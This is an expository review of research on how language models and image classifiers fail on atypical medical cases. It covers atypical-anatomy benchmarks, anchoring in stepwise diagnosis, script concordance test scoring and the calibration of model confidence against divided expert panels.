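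It would also help to know whether the model repeated the doctors' original mistakes, since a repeated mistake would suggest that the same resemblance had misled both. The team planned to measure this, but the "misdiagnoses" column in its summary table seems to count only the cases that the model missed.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. There seems to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026, so the study is better read as history than as evidence about current models.

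### Unusual anatomy in medical images

Images allow a cleaner comparison, because a question can stay the same while the anatomy changes. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, the study in which GPT-5 was 36 points less accurate on atypical images, used 200 photographs, X-rays and other scans. It paired each atypical image with a typical one and asked the same question about both, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little experience of radiology scored 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on atypical anatomy.

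Most of the models' errors were answers that would have been correct for normal anatomy. On hands with extra fingers, the models answered "five" 74% of the time. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models counted two in 96% of cases. GPT-5 answered correctly on 44% of the atypical images, gave the answer for normal anatomy on 49%, and made other errors on the remaining 7%.

The score on typical images probably overstates how well the models interpreted images. A model that ignored the images and always described normal anatomy would get nearly all the typical ones right and all the atypical ones wrong. Some of the 71% may come from such guessing.

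The models also gave users little warning that an answer might be wrong. When allowed to answer "Unsure," leading models did so for 2.5% of atypical images, which they usually got wrong, and 3.1% of typical ones.

Larger models did not do better on atypical anatomy. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on atypical images was 25.0% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 25.9% for the 235-billion-parameter model. The three sizes in between scored from 22.0% to 27.1%. On typical images, accuracy rose from 71% for the smallest model to 78% for the largest.

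More reasoning made little difference either. The table gives accuracy on atypical images at three levels of reasoning effort.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The differences within each row are 1 to 4 points, too small to distinguish from noise with 100 images. A prompt that mentioned rare or non-standard anatomy helped more, raising accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models, though it lowered accuracy by 6 points for the other. The gap between typical and atypical images remained.

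In another experiment, the team changed the prompt to suggest atypical anatomy instead. The models then failed on typical images, even though the normal anatomy was clearly visible, and did better on atypical ones, reversing the earlier gap. The paper concludes that the models' answers depend largely on what the prompt suggests and much less on the image. If so, a mistaken remark in a doctor's referral note could change how a model interprets a scan.

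The reversal also shows that models can become more accurate on atypical cases without getting better at recognizing them. The same thing happened in a small follow-up on clinical decisions, in which three models did better on atypical images than on typical ones. Their reasoning suggested that they preferred the more cautious option whatever the image showed, and that option was right for the atypical patients. The researchers consider this result preliminary, but the preference for caution resembles the over-suspicion that can raise a score on decoys.

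The models also could not reliably say what was unusual. When the team asked whether an image showed anything atypical, most models answered yes for most of the typical images as well as most of the atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at this task, named the relevant variant in only 34% of the atypical images that it had flagged. Some of the typical images may have contained other abnormalities, in which case yes was the correct answer.

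### Knowledge, perception and expectation

A model may misdiagnose an atypical case because it lacks the medical knowledge, misses the unusual finding, or detects the finding but gives more weight to a prior expectation. These causes call for different remedies.

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the errors on images. Counting six fingers takes no medical training, and if knowledge were the problem, we would expect larger models, which know more, to do better, but they didn't. Missing knowledge is harder to rule out for the Japanese cases. GPT-4 certainly knew about appendicitis, but it may have known little about its unusual forms.

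The reversal experiment shows that expectation affects the answer, but not whether the model perceived the anatomy. A model that could not make out the kidneys would have to rely on its expectation, so changing the expectation would change its answer. The same would happen if the model saw one fused kidney but gave more weight to its expectation.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked two models to draw a box around each structure, such as a finger or kidney, then counted the boxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's counts were right for 84% of typical images and 10% of atypical ones. Qwen3-VL's were right for 58% and 18%. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors arise before the model puts its answer into words.

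That inference is uncertain, because a model that expects two kidneys may also draw two boxes. The box counts matched the model's ordinary answers only 62% of the time for Gemini and 46% for Qwen, so the two tasks do not simply reflect the same internal count. The team also found that the models' internal representations of typical and atypical images differed little, but its method averaged over the whole image, which could have hidden a small detail such as an extra finger. The paper concludes that perception and expectation probably both contribute, and that its experiments do not settle where the errors begin.

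More reasoning can correct the weight a model gives to a finding, but it cannot recover a finding that the model never extracted from the image. In a written case, someone has already extracted the findings. This may be why reasoning models caught up with physicians on mARC-QA, the set of written decoys, while extra reasoning had almost no effect on the anatomical images.

### Keeping to a first diagnosis

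Doctors rarely have all the evidence at once. A patient may look typical at first and atypical only after further tests, so the doctor has to revise an early impression. Failing to revise it is called anchoring.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tracked 630 attempts to diagnose blood cancers, each by one model on one case, from the first round of information to the third.

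| First diagnosis | Attempts | Right in the final round | Wrong or only partly right in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 307 | 151 (49%) | 156 (51%) |
| Wrong or only partly right | 323 | 111 (34%) | 212 (66%) |

The examples show that the models gave incomplete diagnoses, not that they settled on a familiar disease and ignored later evidence against it, as these figures alone might suggest. In one case, the first-round diagnosis was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can develop into leukaemia. By the final round, the patient had acute myeloid leukaemia. Models updated their diagnosis but left out details that the full answer required, such as the extensive chromosome abnormalities and the high-risk classification.

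In another case, some models named the right leukaemia and mutation but missed that the disease had returned after treatment. Some models came closest to classic anchoring with a patient whose leukaemia appeared to be in remission. They still described it as a remission in the final round, when molecular tests showed that the treatment had failed.

The paper therefore describes the models as anchored at an early level of detail rather than on the wrong disease. Even this may be too strong, because a right answer required more detail as the rounds went on. In one case, "acute leukemia" was a complete diagnosis in the first round, but the final answer had to include the subtype, the relapse and an earlier stem-cell transplant. A model's grade could therefore drop from right to partly right even if its answer didn't contradict any evidence it had seen.

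Models also had to request the evidence, and they requested least in the final round, when the detailed treatment history first became available. A model that never requests the decisive result will keep its first diagnosis whether or not it is prone to anchoring. In the polychondritis study, where the researchers supplied the results, all four models improved. The models and diseases differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it suggests that models kept their first diagnoses as much because of poor information-seeking as because of anchoring.

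The written reasoning contained few direct signs of anchoring. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,008 reasoning records from 17 models and flagged a reasoning error in 8.8% of them. The review excluded missed findings and incomplete investigations, which the study scored separately. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias among the flagged errors, but the share of records with any reasoning error was far below the share of diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete. Either most of the diagnostic errors did not show in the written reasoning, or they occurred because the model lacked information.

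Models also differed greatly in how often they corrected a wrong or incomplete initial diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they suggest that failure to revise is not inherent in language models. All 32 models were weakest at naming plausible alternative diagnoses, and HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports the same weakness from a separate study.

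### How physicians compare

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* cites an estimate that physicians misdiagnose about one in nine patients overall. The rate is probably higher for atypical patients, since Shikino and colleagues cite research that links atypical presentations to diagnostic error. A model that misses an atypical case may therefore be no worse than the doctor it would assist.

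Language models now often do better than physicians on difficult cases in general. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions covered 76.1% of the useful diagnoses in 67 difficult cases with stomach or bowel symptoms, while gastroenterologists who could use search engines and other reference material covered 45.5%.

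*Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which o1 found the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model in that study was also tested on 143 published case conferences, where doctors discuss difficult patients. It listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%.

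These comparisons do not separate difficult cases by typicality, so the models' lead in the total could still hide a deficit on atypical patients.

Only the anatomical image test measured both people and models on typical and atypical cases here. The students scored eight points lower on atypical anatomy than on typical anatomy, while the average model scored 43 points lower. This is good evidence that those models relied on typicality more than people did when looking at images, although there were only three students and most of the models date from 2025.

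How models compare with physicians on written cases remains an open question. Researchers could give a panel of physicians and current models the same text of the 25 Japanese cases and ask both for five diagnoses. The published cases may be in newer models' training data, so a new set would be better, ideally with a typical case of each disease for comparison.

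## Script concordance tests and scoring against a divided panel

When doctors disagree about a case, a test with one official answer per question marks some of them wrong. The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000, gives partial credit for answers chosen by a minority of an expert panel. The "scripts" are illness scripts, and "concordance" is the match between a test-taker's answers and the panel's. According to *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), the format tests one step of clinical reasoning, the interpretation of new data.

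### From a case to a score

Each question in a script concordance test starts with a short case that leaves room for doubt, then proposes a hypothesis and adds one new finding. In an invented example, a woman of 68 becomes short of breath ten days after a hip operation, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then notices slight swelling in her leg on the operated side. The test-taker rates how this finding changes the likelihood of a lung clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. According to *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, a question can also propose a test or a treatment instead of a diagnosis.

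The swelling could come from a clot in the leg, part of which has travelled to the lung, but legs often swell after hip surgery anyway. Ten experts answer independently. The credit for each answer is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer:

credit(k) = n_k / max_j n_j

| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |
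| −1, slightly less likely | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 0, no change | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| +1, slightly more likely | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2, much more likely | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The test score is the average credit over all questions, usually given as a percentage. A perfect score is always possible, because the most popular answer earns full credit even when the panel is divided. But an expert drawn at random from a profession that votes like this panel would average 70% on this question (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.17). A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without physicians' scores on the same questions.

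### The 750-question benchmark

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues applied the test to language models in a 2025 preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and published an extended version in *NEJM AI* later that year. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, which covered several specialties and countries. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

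The preprint tested four models and the published version ten. The table combines the preprint's results with those in a summary of the published version, PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% | Published |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% | Published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.8% | Preprint |
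| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% | Published |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.5% | Published |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 54.4% | Preprint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% | Published |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the ten tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. Even a good physician loses points whenever the panel is divided, so part of that drop comes from the scoring, and the comparison with physicians is better evidence of a weakness in the models.

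The models, especially the reasoning models, chose the extreme answers, −2 and +2, too often, which McCoy and colleagues call overconfidence. They also found that the models often failed to identify new findings that should change nothing. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview in the student newspaper The Gateway, reports that 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding and that the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time.

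If those figures held for o3, questions with irrelevant findings could account for most of the points it lost. Suppose it earned full credit on a tenth of these questions and an average of 0.2 on the rest. Its average on them would be 0.28, which would account for about 22 of the 32 percentage points it lost overall. This estimate is rough because the 0.2 is a guess and the 90% may describe the ten models together rather than o3 alone.

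PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible when the situation is uncertain. The scores give this limited support. GPT-4o beat three of the four reasoning models in the table, but the best model overall was a reasoning model. Models from different companies differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would compare versions of one model with and without extended reasoning.

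### Newer models on emergency cases

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison in its 2026 revision, which includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An emergency physician wrote questions in the script concordance style about 194 real patients, each with three to five possible diagnoses. New evidence arrived in steps, as it does in an emergency department. After each step, the model rated how the evidence changed the likelihood of a diagnosis and ranked all the possible diagnoses.

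Extended reasoning did not improve the models' agreement with the physicians. GPT-5.2 agreed with them about equally well with and without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with it (its rank correlation with the physicians was 0.591 with extended reasoning and 0.636 without).

With extended reasoning, Claude rated a finding as changing the likelihood of a diagnosis 737 times, up from 418, while GPT-5.2 did so 323 times, down from 354. If these counts are out of all 787 questions, Claude with extended reasoning rated 94% of the findings as changing the likelihood, and GPT-5.2 rated 41% that way. Training a model to reason therefore does not inevitably make it react to nearly every finding. Mehandru and colleagues do not report how often the physicians chose "no change", so we cannot tell which model was closer to the right rate.

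The scoring also differs from that of a standard script concordance test. Two physicians rated each step and a third settled their disagreements, which left one consensus answer per question. The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = |i − j|/4

O_ij is how often the physicians answered i and the model answered j, and E_ij is how often that pair of answers would occur by chance. The weight w_ij penalizes a mismatch, rising from 0 for the same answer to 1 for answers at opposite ends of the scale. The next table applies both methods to the woman with the swollen leg, taking +1 as the consensus.

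| Answer | Credit by votes | Credit by distance (1 − w) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Scoring by votes ignores how far an answer is from the majority's. If all ten experts had chosen +1, a test-taker who answered +2 would get zero, the same as one who answered −2. Scoring by distance corrects this but discards the split in the panel. The split matters here because the two emergency physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The weighted kappa also penalises small unnecessary changes only lightly, which may be why Claude with extended reasoning (0.652) scored almost as well as GPT-5.2 without it (0.677) despite reacting to about twice as many findings.

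The two physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses correlated with each other at 0.766, while the best model's correlated with the consensus at 0.634, so the models still seem to have been behind. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the problem is how models update their beliefs, not only a lack of medical knowledge, because agreement rose when the models also received a physician's explanation of each finding. For GPT-5.2, kappa rose from 0.677 to 0.795. But one of the sample explanations names the least likely diagnosis outright, so some of the gain may come from giving the models the answer.

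Another result in the same paper weakens this interpretation. When the models received all the evidence at once and chose among five diagnoses, GPT-5.2 was right in 61.3% of cases. When the evidence arrived in steps, it was right in 69.6%, and six of the other seven models also did better. If updating were the main weakness, we would expect the models to do worse when the evidence arrived in steps.

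Both models date from late 2025 and have newer successors. *Medmarks* (2026), an open collection of medical benchmarks, includes McCoy's 750 questions with partial-credit scoring, so developers can run newer models on them. The finding that models fall short of attending physicians may be out of date, because it is based on models no newer than o3. On the mARC-QA decoys, the best models caught up with physicians in about a year.

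### Whether a minority answer deserves credit

Medical educators have argued about the script concordance test for years. In 2013, Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage set out the main objections. One was that the scoring treats every panelist's answer as partly right, although some may be mistakes.

Two experts thought the swollen leg meant nothing after hip surgery and one thought it was an important sign. Both views are defensible. The expert who answered −1 may have misread the question or the scale, since it is hard to see why a swollen leg would make a clot less likely, but −1 still earns the same credit as +2.

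Bayes' rule helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement. It gives the odds of a hypothesis H after a finding F:

odds after = odds before × P(F | H) / P(F | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the probability of a clot was 30% and the finding is twice as common in patients with a clot as in those without, the probability rises to 46%. One expert may call that "slightly more likely" and another "much more likely", even though they agree about the medicine. Experts who disagree about whether the finding raises or lowers the probability must think the ratio is on different sides of 1. At most one of them can be right for a given group of patients, even if no study has measured the ratio.

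However, the case may not define the group of patients. "Not H" covers every other cause of breathlessness, and a finding can favour a clot over heart failure but pneumonia over a clot. Two experts with different alternatives in mind can therefore give opposite answers without either making a mistake. The test writer could resolve this ambiguity by naming the main alternative.

An evenly divided panel creates the worst difficulty. If five experts answer −1 and five answer +1, both answers earn full credit and "no change" earns none. A test-taker who thinks the finding points equally both ways gets no credit for an answer halfway between the two camps.

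Defenders of the test reply that experts really do disagree and that hiding this behind one official answer would be worse. The scoping review *Learning-by-Concordance Approach in Health Professions Education* notes that clinical problems often have several valid solutions. Partial credit also limits the effect of one panelist's mistake. Removing the vote for −1 from the example would not change the credit for any other answer.

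Scores tend to rise with training, which is further evidence that the test measures expertise, though weaker than it appears because answers are scored against a panel of experienced physicians. People who trained the same way and worked in the same hospitals will tend to give the same answers, including any mistakes that are common in the profession.

The objection can be right about some questions and the reply about others. The panelists' reasons help to show which applies, as in the case of the man of 88.

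### Avoiding the extremes

Lineberry and colleagues also argued that the scoring favours people who avoid −2 and +2. An invented five-question test shows why. Each question has a different most popular answer, which gets six of the ten votes. The other four votes are split evenly between the two neighbouring answers, or all go to the one neighbour when the most popular answer is −2 or +2.

| Most popular answer | Votes for −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | Credit for a cautious test-taker | Credit for a bold test-taker |
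|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0, 2, 6, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| +2 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average | | 87% | 73% |

Both test-takers know the direction of every change and recognise the irrelevant finding. The cautious one uses only −1, 0 and +1, while the bold one uses only −2, 0 and +2. Their answers show the same medical knowledge, but their scores differ by 13 points. In a real test the gap could be larger, because test writers tend to leave out questions on which the whole panel chooses an extreme answer.

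The models in McCoy's results overused the extremes of the scale, and some of their deficit may come from applying "much more likely" less strictly than physicians do. Knowing how much a finding matters is part of clinical judgment. Most single findings change a diagnosis only a little, and a doctor who treats each one as decisive will change treatment too often. Overusing the extremes shows this error only if the test-taker really believes the changes are large, which an answer of +2 alone doesn't establish.

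A developer could find out by defining the steps in numbers, for example by telling everyone that +2 means the odds have at least tripled. The developer could also rescore the test with only three answers (less likely, unchanged and more likely), which would give the cautious and the bold test-taker the same score. If the models caught up with physicians after either change, their lower scores would have come mostly from how they used the scale.

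The models' reaction to irrelevant findings is harder to explain this way, because choosing +1 instead of 0 is also wrong on a three-answer scale. It could still partly reflect a different reading of the instructions. Almost any finding changes the odds slightly, and a model may count a change that a physician would consider too small to mention.

Answers in the middle of the scale can also earn too much credit. If 30% of the questions contain an irrelevant finding, a test-taker who always answered "no change" would get most or all of the credit for them. With full credit on those questions and an average of 0.25 on the others, that test-taker would score about 48%, not far below Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1%. Scoring questions with irrelevant findings separately from those with informative ones would reveal this strategy, as well as the opposite habit of treating every finding as informative.

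### The size of the panel

The panel sets the scoring key, so its sampling error affects every test-taker. Suppose 60% of all experts would answer +1 to a question and 40% would answer 0. The table shows how often a randomly drawn panel would give the minority's answer the most votes.

| Panel size | Minority answer gets the most votes | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | – |
| 5 | 32% | – |
| 10 | 17% | 20% |
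| 20 | 13% | 12% |

These errors partly cancel out over a long test. In 2005 Robert Gagnon and colleagues compared panels of different sizes and found that more than ten members gave acceptable reliability, though they suggested about 20 for important examinations. A panel of ten can thus be large enough to rank test-takers over hundreds of questions but too small to show which answer most experts would give to a single question. Lineberry and colleagues objected that studies of the test's reliability had mostly ignored this source of error and the chance that an expert would answer differently on another day.

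On a small panel, including the experts' own votes in the key also inflates their scores. In the example with the swollen leg, the ten experts average 70% with their own votes included, but 63% if the test writer removes each expert's vote before scoring that expert. A comparison between models and panel members should therefore remove those votes, since a model has no vote in the key.

Recruiting enough specialists is expensive, so Mehandru and colleagues used three physicians. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* evaluates tests written by AI, which still need clinicians' votes.

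### What one answer per finding leaves out

A multiple-choice exam usually tests only the conclusion, such as the diagnosis, which a model can often reach by matching the case to a prototype. A script concordance test shows which findings the model overrates, underrates or should have ignored. It can also include cases without an agreed answer, which writers of ordinary exams have to leave out.

The test supplies the hypothesis and the finding, so it doesn't measure whether a model would have thought of the diagnosis or asked about the leg. *Does burnout affect clinical reasoning?* describes the test as mainly measuring how people choose between hypotheses. The test also doesn't require an explanation, so a model can choose +1 for a bad reason without the score showing it. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* mentions the difficulty of giving clear feedback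 as a limitation. A developer faces the same difficulty, because a credit of 0.33 may reflect a mistake or a respectable minority opinion.

The score also does not show whether a model can predict disagreement among experts. A model that always answered +1 to the swollen-leg question would score 100%, even if it assigned zero probability to a competent doctor answering otherwise. To reward accurate predictions of the split, a developer would have to ask the model for the probability of each of the five answers and compare those probabilities with the panel's votes.

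## Whether model confidence follows expert disagreement

To judge whether a model is overconfident in an answer, a developer needs a standard to compare its confidence with. For contested cases, there are two possible standards, and they conflict.

### Two standards for the same confidence

The usual standard is a single label for each case. Take all the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence. If 80% of them match their labels, and the same holds at every other level of confidence, the model is calibrated. Researchers usually summarise the departures from this ideal as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and average the gaps:

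ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

The other standard is the expert answer distribution. A model meets it if an expert drawn at random would agree with 80% of the answers that the model gives with 80% confidence. The two standards are the same when all experts agree on every case. They differ if, for example, 60% of experts choose A on every case, because the majority label is then always A.

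| Model's confidence in A | Error against the majority label | Error against the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 points |
| 60% | 40 points | 0 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated to the majority label, but its confidence is 40 points higher than the level of expert agreement. The second model's confidence matches the split among experts, so it looks badly underconfident under the usual scoring against the majority label.

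The right standard for a model's confidence depends on whether later evidence will settle the case. If a biopsy will show which pathologists were right, confidence should match the biopsy results, and the pathologists' votes only help predict them. No later test will settle whether a frail man of 88 should have been given a blood thinner, so the best available target is how the experts split.

A model can meet the second standard without recognising any contested cases. Suppose experts are unanimous on half the cases and split six to four on the rest. A randomly drawn expert then gives the majority's answer 80% of the time, so a model that gives that answer with 80% confidence on every case has no calibration error. Its confidence doesn't show which cases are contested, and detecting this failure requires comparing its confidence with expert agreement on each case.

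### Entropy, distance and rank correlation

Entropy measures how divided a panel is. If p_k is the share of experts who give answer k, then:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

The entropy H of a panel's answers is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly between two answers. It is 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0.97 for six to four. Researchers often divide H by its largest possible value, log₂ K for K answers, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The same formula measures the uncertainty in a model's probabilities.

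Equal entropy does not mean equal opinions. A model that gives A 40% is exactly as uncertain as a panel that gives A 60%, but it favours the other answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence detects this by comparing the two distributions, p and q, with their average:

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no answer in common. The table compares four models with a panel that splits six to four in favour of A.

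| Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy | Divergence from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how consistently a model's uncertainty rises with expert disagreement. The researcher ranks the cases by the entropy of the panel's answers and by the model's uncertainty, then correlates the two rankings. A model that is 99% confident when experts agree and 95% confident when they split six to four would rank the cases well but be poorly calibrated, because 95% is far too high for such a split.

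### Why majority labels produce overconfidence

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers correct a classifier's confidence using majority labels. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's score for each answer by a number T before converting the scores into probabilities. Developers choose T to fit labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

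Suppose this set contains 100 cases on which experts split six to four in favour of A, and the classifier gives A a probability of 0.9 each time. All 100 cases have the label A, so fitting T to the labels moves T towards zero and the probability towards 1. If the developer fits T to the experts' votes instead, the best probability is 0.6, which requires a T of about 5.4.

Real datasets also contain cases that the classifier gets wrong, which raise T, but contested cases still keep it lower than the votes would justify. With one image classifier, Tao and colleagues obtained a T of 2.03 from majority labels and 3.18 from the full votes. In a small artificial dataset where a third kind of point had a 70/30 split, temperature scaling raised the error against the votes from 6.3% to 9.6%. A developer who checked only against majority labels would have missed this, because that error fell from 3.3%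 to 1.1%.

They also argue that the problem grows with disagreement. A model that is 95% confident overstates agreement by 5 points if 90% of experts share its answer and by 35 points if 60% do. This argument assumes that the model is about equally confident in agreed and contested cases, which is the question here. If its confidence fell in step with agreement, the gap between them would not grow. In the classifiers they tested, however, the average gap rose steadily with the entropy of the annotators' labels.

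### Correcting confidence with votes

Their main remedy is to fit the correction to the annotators' votes. The simplest version still uses one temperature. A more flexible version, Dirichlet-Soft, recombines the scores of all the answers. Another version needs only majority labels, which it softens according to the average probability the model gives the labelled answers. If that average is 80%, the method spreads the other 20% evenly over all the possible answers.

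The table shows one classifier's calibration error against the votes on each dataset, in percentage points. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain skin images.

| Correction | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | ISIC 2019 | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 27.8 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
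| One temperature, majority labels | 4.3 | 10.6 | 18.7 | 22.3 |
| Flexible, majority labels | 4.5 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| One temperature, softened labels | 1.6 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| One temperature, one vote per case | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Flexible, all votes | 1.3 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

With majority labels, the flexible method did slightly worse than a single temperature on all four. Even a single temperature did much better with votes, so the choice between majority labels and votes mattered more than the choice of method.

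Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen vote per case worked as well as using all the votes. If 60% of experts favour A on each of 1,000 cases, about 600 of the single votes will be for A, which is enough to fit one temperature. This would make the correction affordable in medicine, where a panel of ten per case is expensive. Single votes do not show which cases are contested, so evaluating that still requires panels.

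The softened labels are less reliable because using them assumes that the model's average uncertainty is similar to the annotators'. For a second classifier on ISIC 2019, they reduced the error only from 17.0 to 15.5 points.

For the skin results, which seem most relevant to expert judgment, Tao and colleagues simulated dermatologists' votes from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. For every melanoma, whether the image was obvious or doubtful, a simulated reader had a 73% chance of answering "melanoma" and a 14% chance of answering "mole". The experiment therefore shows that the correction can match an average rate of disagreement for each condition, but it does not show whether confidence falls on the particular melanomas that would divide real dermatologists. Tao and colleagues recommend testing on datasets with several real readings per image.

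A single temperature also cannot separate contested cases from agreed ones if the classifier gives both the same scores. In the earlier example, where half the cases were unanimous and half split six to four, the best temperature would set confidence to 80% on all of them. The team tried a method that chooses a temperature for each case, and it did no better than a single temperature, but they trained it on majority labels, so a version trained on votes might do better.

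### Images that divide people but not models

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with human disagreement, case by case. It uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10H photographs, each labelled by 51 people, and 3,572 photographs of faces from FER+. For each face, up to ten people each chose one of eight emotions.

The rank correlation between a single classifier's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight classifiers raised the correlation only slightly. The classifiers' uncertainty was therefore related to human disagreement, but much too weakly to identify the divisive images reliably.

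The researchers also counted how often each side was unanimous.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi regard the second row as the critical failure, because a system that asks for human review only when models disagree would never send those images to a person. The 50.4% is less alarming than it looks, since a single dissenter makes a panel of 51 "divided". If each person independently slipped on 2% of photographs, all 51 would agree on only 36% of them (0.98⁵¹), almost exactly the observed share. Eight people with the same error rate would agree on 85%, close to the models' 83.5%. The difference in unanimity could therefore come almost entirely from comparing 51 people with eight models.

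Slips explain only part of the disagreement on CIFAR-10H. They would produce an average entropy of about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the actual average was 0.075, so people really did disagree about some photographs. But most photographs with any disagreement fell well below that average, meaning only one or two of the 51 people dissented. The order of these photographs by entropy is largely accidental, which lowers the correlation that even an ideal model could reach. Splitting the 51 people into two groups and correlating the groups' entropies would show how high that limit is.

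The models were also right on all but eight of the 5,044 photographs in the second row. When a photograph shows a cat and a few people misread it, high confidence in "cat" is justified.

FER+ gives a fairer comparison because the human panels were about as large as the group of models. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the faces and models on 56.3%, a difference that panel size does not explain. The models were still unanimous more often when people agreed (81% of those faces) than when people disagreed (46%). People also disagreed slightly less on faces where the models were highly confident. The average human entropy was 0.156 for faces on which the models' average confidence exceeded 0.95, compared with 0.247 for all faces.

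Singh and Pakrashi note that models trained on one label per image get no information about ambiguity, so one would expect them to agree with each other confidently. They also suggest that the models matched people better on FER+ because its training labels came from majority votes. Human disagreement also ranges more widely on faces, which could produce the same result. The models are small image classifiers, so these results may not carry over to large language models.

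### Ways to obtain a language model's confidence

A classifier returns a probability for every answer, but a language model returns text, so a developer has to choose how to extract its confidence. The developer can ask the model for a percentage, read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answers, such as "A" and "B", or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses the third method, treating agreement between repeated answers as a proxy for uncertainty.

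These methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model gives "prescribe" a probability of 0.72 for a patient. Over many repetitions at a temperature of 1, it would recommend the drug 72% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it would do so 87% of the time, and at zero every time, so the count depends on a setting unrelated to the patient. The measurements of overconfidence on the mARC-QA decoys have this weakness.

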